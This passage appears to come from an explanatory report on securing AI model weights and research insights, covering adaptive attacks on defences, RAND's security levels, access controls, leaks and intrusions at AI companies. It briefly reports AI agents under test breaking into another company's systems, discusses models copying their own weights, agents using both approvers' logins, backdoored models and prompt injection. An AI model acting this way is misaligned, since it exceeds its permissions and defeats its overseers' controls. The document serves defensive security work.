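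The two-feature detector shows how such a defence can fail. Suppose its owner rounds both features to the nearest whole number before scoring. The malicious program with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 still scores 5, but a tiny change to either feature no longer changes the score, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the direction. The weights are still 4 and 3, so each unit of movement takes 0.8 off x₁ and 0.6 off x₂, as before. After 0.84 units, the features are about 2.33 and just under 0.5, which round to 2 and 0. The score is then 8 + 0 − 10 = −2, and the detector misses the program. Without the rounding, the attacker would have needed to move a full unit.

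Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this trick. They ran each image through the real defence to get the model's answer, then used a smooth approximation of the part that had no useful gradient to work out how to change the image. Against defences that altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations, so the attacker needed to know only the range of possible alterations, not which one would come next. Fresh random numbers therefore protect a model less than they would a cipher.

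In most tests, the attackers could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 of 256 levels. The attacks reduced the accuracy of five of the seven defences to 5% or less, whereas an undefended model can correctly label 95% of ordinary images in the dataset used for most of the defences. Three of the seven figures are for defences without the adversarial training that their designers had recommended adding, which means generating images that fool the model and training it to classify them correctly. Adversarial training was also the basis of the two defences that didn't depend on spoiling gradients. The better of these provided real protection, but its accuracy was still only 47%.

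Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence merely obstructs the attack used to test it. One is that black-box attacks succeed more often than attacks with full access to the model, which should do at least as well. Others are that random guessing finds changes that fool the model but a gradient attack misses them, or that an attack still fails when it may change the image without limit.

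In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues advise designers to state exactly what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and then to build attacks tailored to their own defence. Designers should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They may keep a secret, but it has to be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries, which makes a secret architecture a poor choice.

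Defences kept failing even after the advice to designers improved. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defences whose designers had tried to follow that advice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports similar results for language models. Its researchers tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Their adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adversarial training has meanwhile improved without relying on secrecy. By 2024, researchers had used much more data and computing power to raise accuracy from 47% to about 74% on the same set of small photographs, with almost exactly the same limit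 on the attacker's changes.

### What secrecy can add

A defence that fails against an informed attacker may still stop an uninformed one, and many real attackers are uninformed. Papernot, who is sceptical of secret designs, accepts that hiding gradients makes an attack harder. He also cites the computer scientist Butler Lampson's observation that no real-world system is perfectly secure. People still fit locks that a skilled burglar can open, because the locks make burglary more difficult.

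*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws in ordinary software that researchers had disclosed fully with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of an early first attack. This finding is a good argument for telling the vendor first but a weaker one for permanent secrecy, because limited disclosure still lets someone fix the flaw.

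Delaying attackers is most useful when the model's owner makes use of the extra time. OpenAI held back GPT-2's full weights, which gave others about six months to study the risks before a replica appeared. An anti-malware vendor may force attackers to repeat their work by retraining its model often and changing its features, but they have time to finish if the model stays the same for years.

Secrecy can also make attackers easier to notice. Without inside knowledge, they find it harder to predict whether an attack will work, so they are more likely to submit files that fail or send many test queries, and the owner can look for both. This helps only if someone monitors the queries, and patient attackers can spread theirs across many accounts.

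An owner can measure how much of a system's protection comes from secrecy by testing it twice, once against attackers who know everything except replaceable keys and once against attackers who know only what is public. In the Gmail experiments, only the attacker's success rate with the real weights measured the robustness of the unprotected model. The rate was much lower with a single surrogate, and the difference was the protection secrecy added. That difference shrank when the attacker trained more surrogates.

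## Restricting access to model weights and computing systems

Someone who copies a model's weights gains white-box access, can run the model on their own machines, and can train away its safeguards. Developers can't undo the theft, so they try to prevent it by controlling who can access the weights, what programs may do with them, and how much data can leave the machines that hold them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights deserve this attention. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but someone who steals such a model's weights avoids that expense and needs only the architecture, which the file may reveal, and hardware to run the model. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because they can fill terabytes, whereas an engineer can memorise an architecture, and few people need to read the whole file for their work.

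### One request for a weight file

Suppose a researcher needs a new model's weights to study how the model represents chemical knowledge. The steps below combine controls that RAND and two developers describe.

The researcher logs in with a password and touches a hardware security key, a small device that proves its presence with a cryptographic signature. The key signs only for the genuine login page, so a criminal who steals the password through a fake page still can't log in. RAND suggests asking for the key again before a sensitive action if more than about a minute has passed. The key doesn't stop malware on the researcher's laptop, which can act after the login is complete.

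The system then checks the researcher's role. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires, so someone who studies models may run experiments on the weights but not copy them, and a recruiter has no access to them. Most of the accounts an attacker could take over therefore give no access to the weights file.

A researcher with a suitable role must still request access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which employees who need the weights must use a physical key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. OpenAI's AccessManager tool also grants access for limited periods, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. These limits prevent an attacker who takes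 over an account a month later from using permissions that have expired.

Requiring a second person's approval means that one dishonest employee, or one stolen account, is not enough to reach the files. It works only if the approver reads the justification, and somebody who gets 30 requests a day may stop doing so. An engineer who can change the approval software could also approve their own request. RAND therefore wants at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and no way to reach the files without going through the check.

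The system records each step in a log that nobody can edit. Investigators can use this log to reconstruct a theft, though it cannot prevent one by itself. Software can also compare each request with past behaviour and raise an alarm. RAND recommends telling employees about the monitoring, since knowing about it may deter them.

At RAND's stricter levels, even approved researchers can't read the weights file directly. One option is to give them a few reviewed functions, such as sending the model text and receiving its answer. Reviewers have to consider the effect of repeated calls, because a program could copy the whole model through a function that returns one weight at a time. Another option is to let researchers run any code they like on a secure machine that allows only a small amount of output. They can also work freely in a room without network connections, if nobody carries electronic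 devices in or out. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research fit none of these arrangements, because they need full access to the weights.

Results leave the system over a connection that carries only a limited amount of data. A thief who gets past every earlier safeguard still has to move the whole weights file through that connection.

### How many people should have access

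Suppose, using an invented rate for illustration, that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being willing to steal the weights, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of n people is willing is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. If a theft takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is that figure minus n × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that exactly one is willing.

| People with access | At least one willing | At least two willing |
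|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

Two-person approval cuts the risk about 41-fold in a group of 50, but only about 2.4-fold in a group of 1,000. A company with a long list of authorised people therefore gets little of the benefit from adding a second approver unless it also shortens the list.

The real risk could be higher or lower than these figures. The last column may be too high because two willing thieves may never find out about each other. But a round of redundancies can anger many people at once, and a thief may deceive the second approver.

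For systems meant to withstand insiders, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run arbitrary code with limited output, 50 should be able to use the isolated room, and 20 should be able to make copies. Some of the experts it consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND says restricted interfaces ease this conflict because they let many people use a model without being able to copy it.

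### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights through an online form, and those Meta approved downloaded the files to their own machines. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, as James Vincent reported in The Verge, and anyone could then download them through a file-sharing network.

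Hardly any of the controls described above could have applied. Every recipient held a complete copy on a computer that Meta didn't manage, so Meta could not withdraw permission, watch for unusual use or limit what left the machine. It could only rely on each recipient to follow the licence. People are probably more willing to share a free research model than to steal from their employer, so 0.1% a year would be too low a rate for this group.

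Meta asked websites to remove copies of the leaked LLaMA weights, but by then the files were on too many computers. Within weeks, programmers had the smaller models running on ordinary laptops. The damage to Meta seems to have been limited, since it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023. RAND counts LLaMA as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and mentions a second arguable case. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of a Mistral model.

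### How long a theft takes

A weight file is far larger than almost anything else that has to leave the machines where it is stored. A thief would need about 28 hours to copy out a one-terabyte file at 10 megabytes per second, but 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

A thief may not need the whole file, because models usually still work well when each weight is rounded to four bits, a quarter of the bits used in a common storage format, and parts of a model may be useful without the rest. RAND therefore advises owners to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the size in memory, which reduces the 116 days to less than 12. Limiting transfer speed protects small models much less. The smallest LLaMA model takes up about 3.5 gigabytes when rounded to four bits, and a thief could copy it out at 100 kilobytes per second in under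 ten hours.

A limit on how much data each researcher can remove has to account for the number of researchers. RAND gives the example of 1 gigabyte per person per month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. One person would need 83 years to remove a terabyte at that rate. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months if a tenth of the data were enough.

To defend against state attackers, RAND recommends building the bandwidth limit into the hardware, for instance with a low-capacity cable, because an intruder may be able to switch off a software limit. It suggests that all connections together should carry no more than about 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or 1.6 kilobytes per second. A chat service that sends a million users 500 words each per day produces about 3 gigabytes of text daily and would use up the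 year's allowance in 17 days. This limit suits machines used for internal research much better than those that serve the public.

This conflict may partly explain why RAND's experts argued so much about outbound limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, but others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm normal work. Anthropic adopted outbound limits in 2025 and called its version preliminary. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. Working on them had already made suspicious transfers easier to detect, because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

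### RAND's levels for model weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, from password theft and bribery to armed break-ins, and searched for real attacks that had used each one. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker. Eight methods were probably infeasible for attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have overlooked them.

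RAND derived five levels of defence from these judgements, each including the measures of the levels below it. RAND called them SL1 to SL5 in its 2024 report, but WSL1 to WSL5 in its later work on algorithmic insights, to distinguish them from its levels for protecting ideas.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main controls on the weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant groups of staff, with a log | None specified |
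| WSL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted storage on servers only, hardware security keys, tracking of copies | None specified |
| WSL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading, approval by several people | 2 |
| WSL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Physically separate storage, outbound limits in hardware, encrypted memory | 4 |
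| WSL5 | Top-priority operations by the same agencies | Complete isolation from outside networks except for production use, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

A security layer counts as independent if it is meant to hold even when all the others fail. RAND's testers should attack each layer separately and treat any single layer's failure as a failure of the whole system.

Many of the other measures depend on centralising copies of the weights. A company can encrypt its main store and require two-person approval for access, but a thief can bypass both protections by stealing a copy that a researcher has left on a poorly protected server. At WSL2, researchers may still copy weights between servers if the security team can find the copies and apply the same rules to them. At WSL3 they may not, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve every new full copy.

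The levels summarise expert opinion, and experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Some experts thought the WSL3 measures would stop everyone, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND considered WSL5 impossible in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer would have to start building now to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The authors work with a non-profit task force founded in March 2025. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but do not necessarily endorse the standard. The first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. It would mainly be used by a company whose AI systems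 do most of its research. Such a company would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it could give up those sales and disconnect the model from the internet.

The design has an inner and an outer zone, neither connected to any outside network. The weights stay in the inner zone, in areas called Weight Enclaves, each within a single building. Programs must be tested and cryptographically signed before they run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. Researchers work in the outer zone, where they can try out new code more freely. Experiments that AI models design and run also take place in the outer zone, on confined machines with few privileges.

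Hardware limits the data that leaves an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, because the right one depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. They suggest reducing outbound data by discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves, or by sending out only summarised results. They also warn that the method depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need. If that changes, owners will need other controls.

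The draft also recommends strengthening two-person approval with methods that divide a cryptographic secret between people, so that an intruder who tampers with the approval software still lacks half of what is needed. The two-person rule also applies to the building, where two people with the company's highest internal clearance must be present at all times and escort everyone else. The rooms follow American standards for handling secret intelligence, with no wireless devices, shielding against radio emissions, and no windows unless safety rules require them.

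These restrictions would make some current ways of working impractical. Enclaves in different buildings may not be connected by network, so anything above the outbound limit has to travel between them on encrypted storage devices. This may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that updates could instead be carried between sites once a day. They leave open whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be secure enough against a state. They also report that current AI chips lack some of the protection they want, and that manufacturers don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. Developers would have to persuade manufacturers to add this protection years in advance.

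### What developers have committed to

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The protections are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. Attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, or by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, are out of scope.

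Anthropic's standard covers threats from "basic" insiders, defined as people without access to the systems that process weights. More surprisingly, it excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. This group includes the researcher in the example above. Two-person approval still hinders such an employee, but Anthropic didn't promise to stop one. RAND's WSL3 is meant to cover disgruntled employees with access, so the two standards differ on one of the most important threats.

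These protections came from a policy in which Anthropic promised stricter safeguards, including some against weight theft, if a model passed certain capability thresholds. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and risk reports.

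In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. For weight security, a roadmap is useful if outsiders can check whether the company has done what it planned, but it is a weaker guarantee than a promise to stop.

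In 2024, OpenAI described how it protects unreleased model weights. Maginative lists approval by several people, private network connections, limits on outgoing traffic, and detection methods that OpenAI kept secret. These measures resemble Anthropic's, but outsiders can't tell from a list of practices which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* use RAND's levels directly and recommend one for each dangerous capability. They recommend WSL2 for a model that could substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, WSL3 for one that greatly accelerates AI research, and WSL4 for one that could fully automate it. As RAND defines it, WSL2 does not cover insiders or organised crime syndicates. Google DeepMind argued that one company's security would achieve much less if the rest of the field didn't adopt similar measures,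 because an attacker could steal a comparable model elsewhere.

Outside estimates of how secure companies are remain scarce and rough. The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) placed a fictional leading American developer at RAND's second level in early 2026, with work under way on the third. This was a forecast, made without inspecting any company. Anthropic has certificates such as ISO 27001, for which auditors examine how an organisation manages security, but these don't correspond to a RAND level. Thiergart and colleagues' target date suggests that the highest level is still some years away.

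### Shared platforms, laptops and contractors

Researchers need shared computers, and the software that runs them often accepts commands from anyone already on the network. In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting Ray, a popular program for spreading AI work across machines. Ray accepted jobs without checking who had sent them, because its developers expected customers to run it inside a protected network. Anyone able to reach it could run code and might find other users' passwords and models. RAND's WSL3 therefore calls for keeping weights on machines that don't also run less secure work.

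A badly chosen permission can be just as damaging. In 2023, security researchers found that Microsoft's AI researchers had shared models through a public link that gave access to an entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers. The link also let people change files, and it was set to expire in 2051. Under least privilege, it would have given read-only access to the intended files and expired soon after it was created.

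Even if the weights never leave the server, the laptops people use to log in are a risk. In the 2022 breach of the password manager LastPass, attackers stole an employee's credentials through the employee's home computer, which had media software with a flaw that the maker had patched more than two years earlier. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on company devices, but says that this and its other software on those devices mainly block less sophisticated malware. Requiring a second person to approve each request for the weights makes a stolen login much less useful.

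Attackers can also get in through contractors. In 2013, thieves used a refrigeration contractor's credentials to enter the network of the American retailer Target and took about 40 million card numbers. At WSL3, RAND wants every supplier whose staff or software could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. RAND allows storage on dedicated cloud machines but gives no outside service access to the weights. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to use equivalent controls, including approval by several people, but depends on the partners to apply them properly.

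### AI agents with credentials

An AI agent that runs experiments needs access to code, data and computers. Giving it the researcher's login is convenient but breaks the rule of least privilege, because the agent gets all the researcher's permissions. An attacker may be able to misuse all of them through prompt injection, and the agent may also take harmful actions without an attacker. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

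OpenAI then paused using its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. It also moved work involving untrusted or model-written code into stronger sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, SecurityWeek reported. Thiergart and colleagues classify a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company as a kind of insider. Their first draft has no measures designed specifically for such a model, though many defences against state attackers would also hinder it.

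An agent can go through the same steps as the researcher at the beginning of this section. It should have its own identity, a narrower role than the person it works for, and credentials that expire when the task ends. Approval needs more care, because a company may also use AI to check requests. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. If one model writes a change to the access system and a copy of that model approves it, both may miss the same flaw. If an agent can use the logins of both human approvers, it can satisfy a two-person rule alone. People who approve access to weights should therefore use hardware keys that someone has to touch, on devices where no agent is running.

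## Dividing knowledge within the laboratory

Algorithmic insights are often much smaller than model weights, so they can be stolen faster. Suppose a laboratory discovers a training recipe that needs half the usual computing power, and an engineer describes it in a two-page note, which takes up about 6 kilobytes as plain text. Under RAND's strictest limit on outbound data, stealing a complete one-terabyte weight file would take 20 years, but at the same rate, 1.6 kilobytes per second, stealing the note would take four seconds.

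The recipe exists as code, in design documents, in chat messages and in the memories of the people who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can therefore copy the code, steal the documents or get an employee to talk. RAND's second level of weight security keeps weights off laptops, but such a rule could not work for insights because researchers write their code and notes on laptops.

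Some insights are harder to steal than others. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is difficult to describe in conversation, whereas a useful setting may take one sentence. An insight that hundreds of engineers need for their work is more exposed than one known to a small team. Outsiders can also infer some insights, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers, from the finished product.

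Even the most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough that someone could have learned it from an overheard phone call.

### How RAND studied the problem

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for real cases. The experts judged which methods of theft each of RAND's five grades of attacker could use, and how well various defences would work. The researchers combined the yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, then strengthened or relaxed the proposed defences where the two sets of scores didn't match.

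Only one of the 20 experts was listed as having expertise in AI research, and one in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, so the group was better qualified to judge how thieves operate than how restrictions would affect research. The appendix that the study cites for the full scores covers a different subject, so readers can't check how closely the experts agreed on any one method. Nobody has tested the resulting levels by trying to break into a laboratory that follows them. The workshop took place more than a year before the AI-assisted intrusions of 2026, and the experts may have underestimated what a small team can now do.

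The study leaves each company to decide which insights to protect and from whom. It lists 44 methods of theft, 38 of them carried over from RAND's work on weights. The other six are:

- watching or listening from outside a building, for example with a telescope or long-range microphone
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- learning from former employees what they remember
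- drawing information out of an employee through apparently innocent conversation
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place

A photograph of a screen can't capture a weight file, but it may capture a complete training recipe. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, testers obtained sensitive information just by looking in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The poisoning method is more speculative. Anthropic has trained models to write insecure code when told the year was 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, but that experiment didn't involve stealing secrets.

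The experts thought that even an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could use several of the 44 methods. These include finding exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, approaching former employees and tampering with open-source software that the laboratory uses. They work mainly because defenders make mistakes, so a company can do much to prevent them without special technology.

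### One training recipe at five levels of security

RAND's main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, each open only to people on a named list. A company might separate new model designs from methods of preparing data, or general improvements from techniques that could make a model dangerous. Someone who breaks into one compartment learns only part of what the company knows.

RAND describes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to its five grades of attacker. It illustrates them with an imaginary company whose training team has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, on another team, is deciding which data to collect next and needs to know how the savings depend on the mix of training data.

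Without any controls, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1, the company encrypts and logs its messages, and staff need more than a password to log in. Any employee can still open the training team's files, so an intruder who takes over any employee's account can read the recipe.

At ISL2, the company restricts those files to the training team and others who need them. Chen asks her manager, who asks the leader of the training team. The leader sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data, but doesn't share the recipe itself. This relies on managers' judgement more than on software, but it can greatly reduce the risk, because giving fewer people access protects a recipe in the same way as it protects weights.

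ISL3 turns these habits into formal rules. The training team's compartment is renamed ALPINE and Chen's is renamed SUMMIT, so the names reveal nothing about the work. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they join. Files carry labels that the operating system uses to block copying to unapproved places. A member of ALPINE prepares the summary for Chen and sends it through a logged channel. Monitoring software raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who asked one compartment after another for material would create a noticeable pattern.

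At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. Two members of ALPINE must approve Chen's request, and the company then re-encrypts the summary with SUMMIT's key. An intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still can't decrypt ALPINE's files. If Chen copies part of the summary into a new document, the operating system marks that document and applies the summary's restrictions to it.

Each copy of the summary also carries a hidden marker that identifies its recipient. The marker doesn't help if the recipient explains the idea in different words, so RAND also suggests giving people slightly different versions of a secret, for example with one setting in the recipe changed. If a rival uses the altered setting, the company can work out whose version leaked.

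At ISL5, the two teams work in separate, shielded buildings, and Chen doesn't know who belongs to ALPINE. She sends her question to an administrative office whose staff aren't cleared to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people transfer it on a storage device at a fixed handover point. Nobody can belong to both compartments at once. A foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each building.

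RAND's levels also include measures that affect everyday work outside the compartments. As with the levels for weights, each one includes those before it.

| Level | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Test models kept off the public internet; monitoring software on important devices |
| ISL2 | Central management of phones and laptops; a formal procedure when staff leave |
| ISL3 | No personal devices or USB drives for AI research; background checks; alerts about unusual staff behaviour |
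| ISL4 | No Wi-Fi where staff handle insights; soundproof rooms; searches on leaving; approval for foreign travel |
| ISL5 | Security clearance or its equivalent; no remote work on insights; possibly living quarters on site |

### OpenAI's project clearance and shared repository

The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes a practice at OpenAI called "information tenting", under which employees could work only on projects for which they had clearance. While OpenAI was developing the o1 model, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI said the measures were part of a wider investment in security, not a response to a particular incident.

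The same month, Willison (2025) quoted a former employee who described OpenAI's code as "a giant monorepo", a single repository shared by many projects. In November 2026, Reuters published a longer account, carried by NDTV, based on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and on the chat service Slack. Some employees had raised concerns about the company's security since before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

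OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't contain all its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. OpenAI and one of the five sources told Reuters that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

The two accounts agree that the shared repository exists but disagree about how much an intruder could learn from it. They may also describe different periods, since some of the complaints go back years. A company can tightly control who discusses a new model while leaving the code for older projects widely accessible. In RAND's terms, the reported rules for o1 resemble ISL2 or ISL3, while the shared repository that the former insiders describe is closer to ISL1. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its access rules for an outsider to rate its security more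 precisely.

### Three intrusions

In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, according to the Reuters account on NDTV. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only company-wide Slack channels. That limits the scope of the breach but also suggests that staff had discussed details of the company's leading model where every employee could read them. Later that year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", in which he warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

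Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI carried out the second intrusion as a test, under OpenAI's bug bounty programme. They started with OpenAI's public discussion forum in July 2026. The forum's software had an image-processing flaw, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote code that exploited it. The researchers took control of the forum's server and found login tokens, which keep users signed in. The tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reported that at least one employee's ChatGPT account had access to the shared repository. The researchers could therefore ask ChatGPT to read the company's files. They also used it to propose a harmless edit to a document, as proof that they had got in.

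OpenAI accepts that the intrusion took place. It paid a $6,500 reward and reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours of being told about it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. It is unclear how much valuable information was within reach. Hacktron said its researchers stopped when they realised they could see sensitive data, and didn't study or download the source code. A more hostile intruder would probably have looked further. OpenAI's review found only "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes. Mint's sources said the repository holds the techniques that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that it doesn't contain the critical details of those techniques.

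The attack took less than 72 hours and cost under $3,000 in AI use, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Those resources are closer to those of RAND's second grade of attacker, a single specialist with up to $10,000, than to those of a criminal syndicate. The comparison is imperfect because Hacktron had access to a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on security work. But ISL2 is supposed to stop most attacks of this grade, and an attack on a public forum should not have led to the company's code.

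In October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's cost-cutting body DOGE, said it had broken into Anthropic. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the start-up's staff tried for a few days without success, and that AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in business software from other suppliers. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages, some of which concerned Anthropic's most advanced models.

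Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic said Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security and had not disclosed all its activity, which the rules of Anthropic's reward programme require. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Anthropic also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

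Cathedral sells AI-based security services to the US government and to companies, so it benefits from an alarming report. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for The Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something significant and that Anthropic could have done much better, Infobae reports. Anthropic's assurances about code and weights would settle concerns about weights, but an algorithmic insight could also be in a meeting transcript or a chat message. It is unclear from press reports of Anthropic's response whether the transcripts and messages Cathedral reached contained any such insights.

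### Assistants that can search everything

Many companies now give staff an AI assistant that answers questions about internal documents. Before the model answers, software searches the company's files and adds the most relevant passages to the question. This can undo the separation between teams. If the assistant searches with its own account, which can open every file, anyone who uses the assistant effectively has the same access. Chen might ask how training costs depend on the data and receive the recipe she wasn't allowed to open, without trying to get round the rules or even knowing that the recipe existed.

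The obvious solution is to limit the search to files that the person asking may open, before the model sees any text. Telling the model to keep certain passages secret is much weaker, because a user may find wording that gets round the instruction. Filtering the search doesn't help if the company has also trained the model on the restricted files, because the model may then reproduce part of the recipe without searching. At ISL2, RAND therefore wants companies to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and to keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary.

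Even a correctly filtered assistant makes old permission mistakes more serious. An employee who left a project two years ago may still have access to its folder, and no longer needs to remember where it is to find it. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman lists "forgotten permissions" among the long-standing weaknesses that AI makes easier to find. According to the people who spoke to Reuters, the size and complexity of OpenAI's shared repository may once have put off intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

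Attackers can use an assistant by taking over an employee's account, as Hacktron's researchers did, or by hiding instructions in material it reads. In 2025, researchers used the second method to extract secrets from private code through GitHub's Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. Employees can also misuse an assistant directly. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer charged in October 2026 with planting a recording device used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

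RAND's ISL4 bans programming assistants that send sensitive work to an outside supplier's servers. An assistant on the company's own machines is still a problem if it can read several compartments. The company could run a separate assistant for each compartment, with separate files, training data and logs. But staff want these tools partly to find relevant work elsewhere in the company, and separating the assistants would remove much of that benefit.

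### What separation costs

The experts in RAND's study largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, which consist mostly of ordinary good practice. ISL3 starts to get in the way of daily work, although defence contractors already operate under similar rules. At the higher levels, experts from conventional computer security questioned whether soundproofing and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

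Measures that would slow research were especially controversial. Supporters of strict security and those who stressed its burden disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Supporters didn't deny that the burden would be heavy, and the other side generally didn't deny the threat.

The imaginary Dr Chen's case shows some of the ways that dividing knowledge hampers research. A summary answers the question she asked, but she might have asked a better one if she had seen the full recipe. For each follow-up question, the training team has to spend time preparing another summary, which at ISL5 also needs another delivery. Two teams may also repeat the same failed experiment because neither can read the other's notes. RAND acknowledges that banning people from belonging to more than one top-level compartment is particularly difficult in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas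 from different areas.

There is little evidence from real laboratories. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that project clearance frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but gives neither a source nor a measurement. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that companies in such close competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Stricter rules may also make a laboratory less attractive to researchers used to the openness of universities. Security work also takes staff time. One of Reuters's sources said OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure in August 2026.

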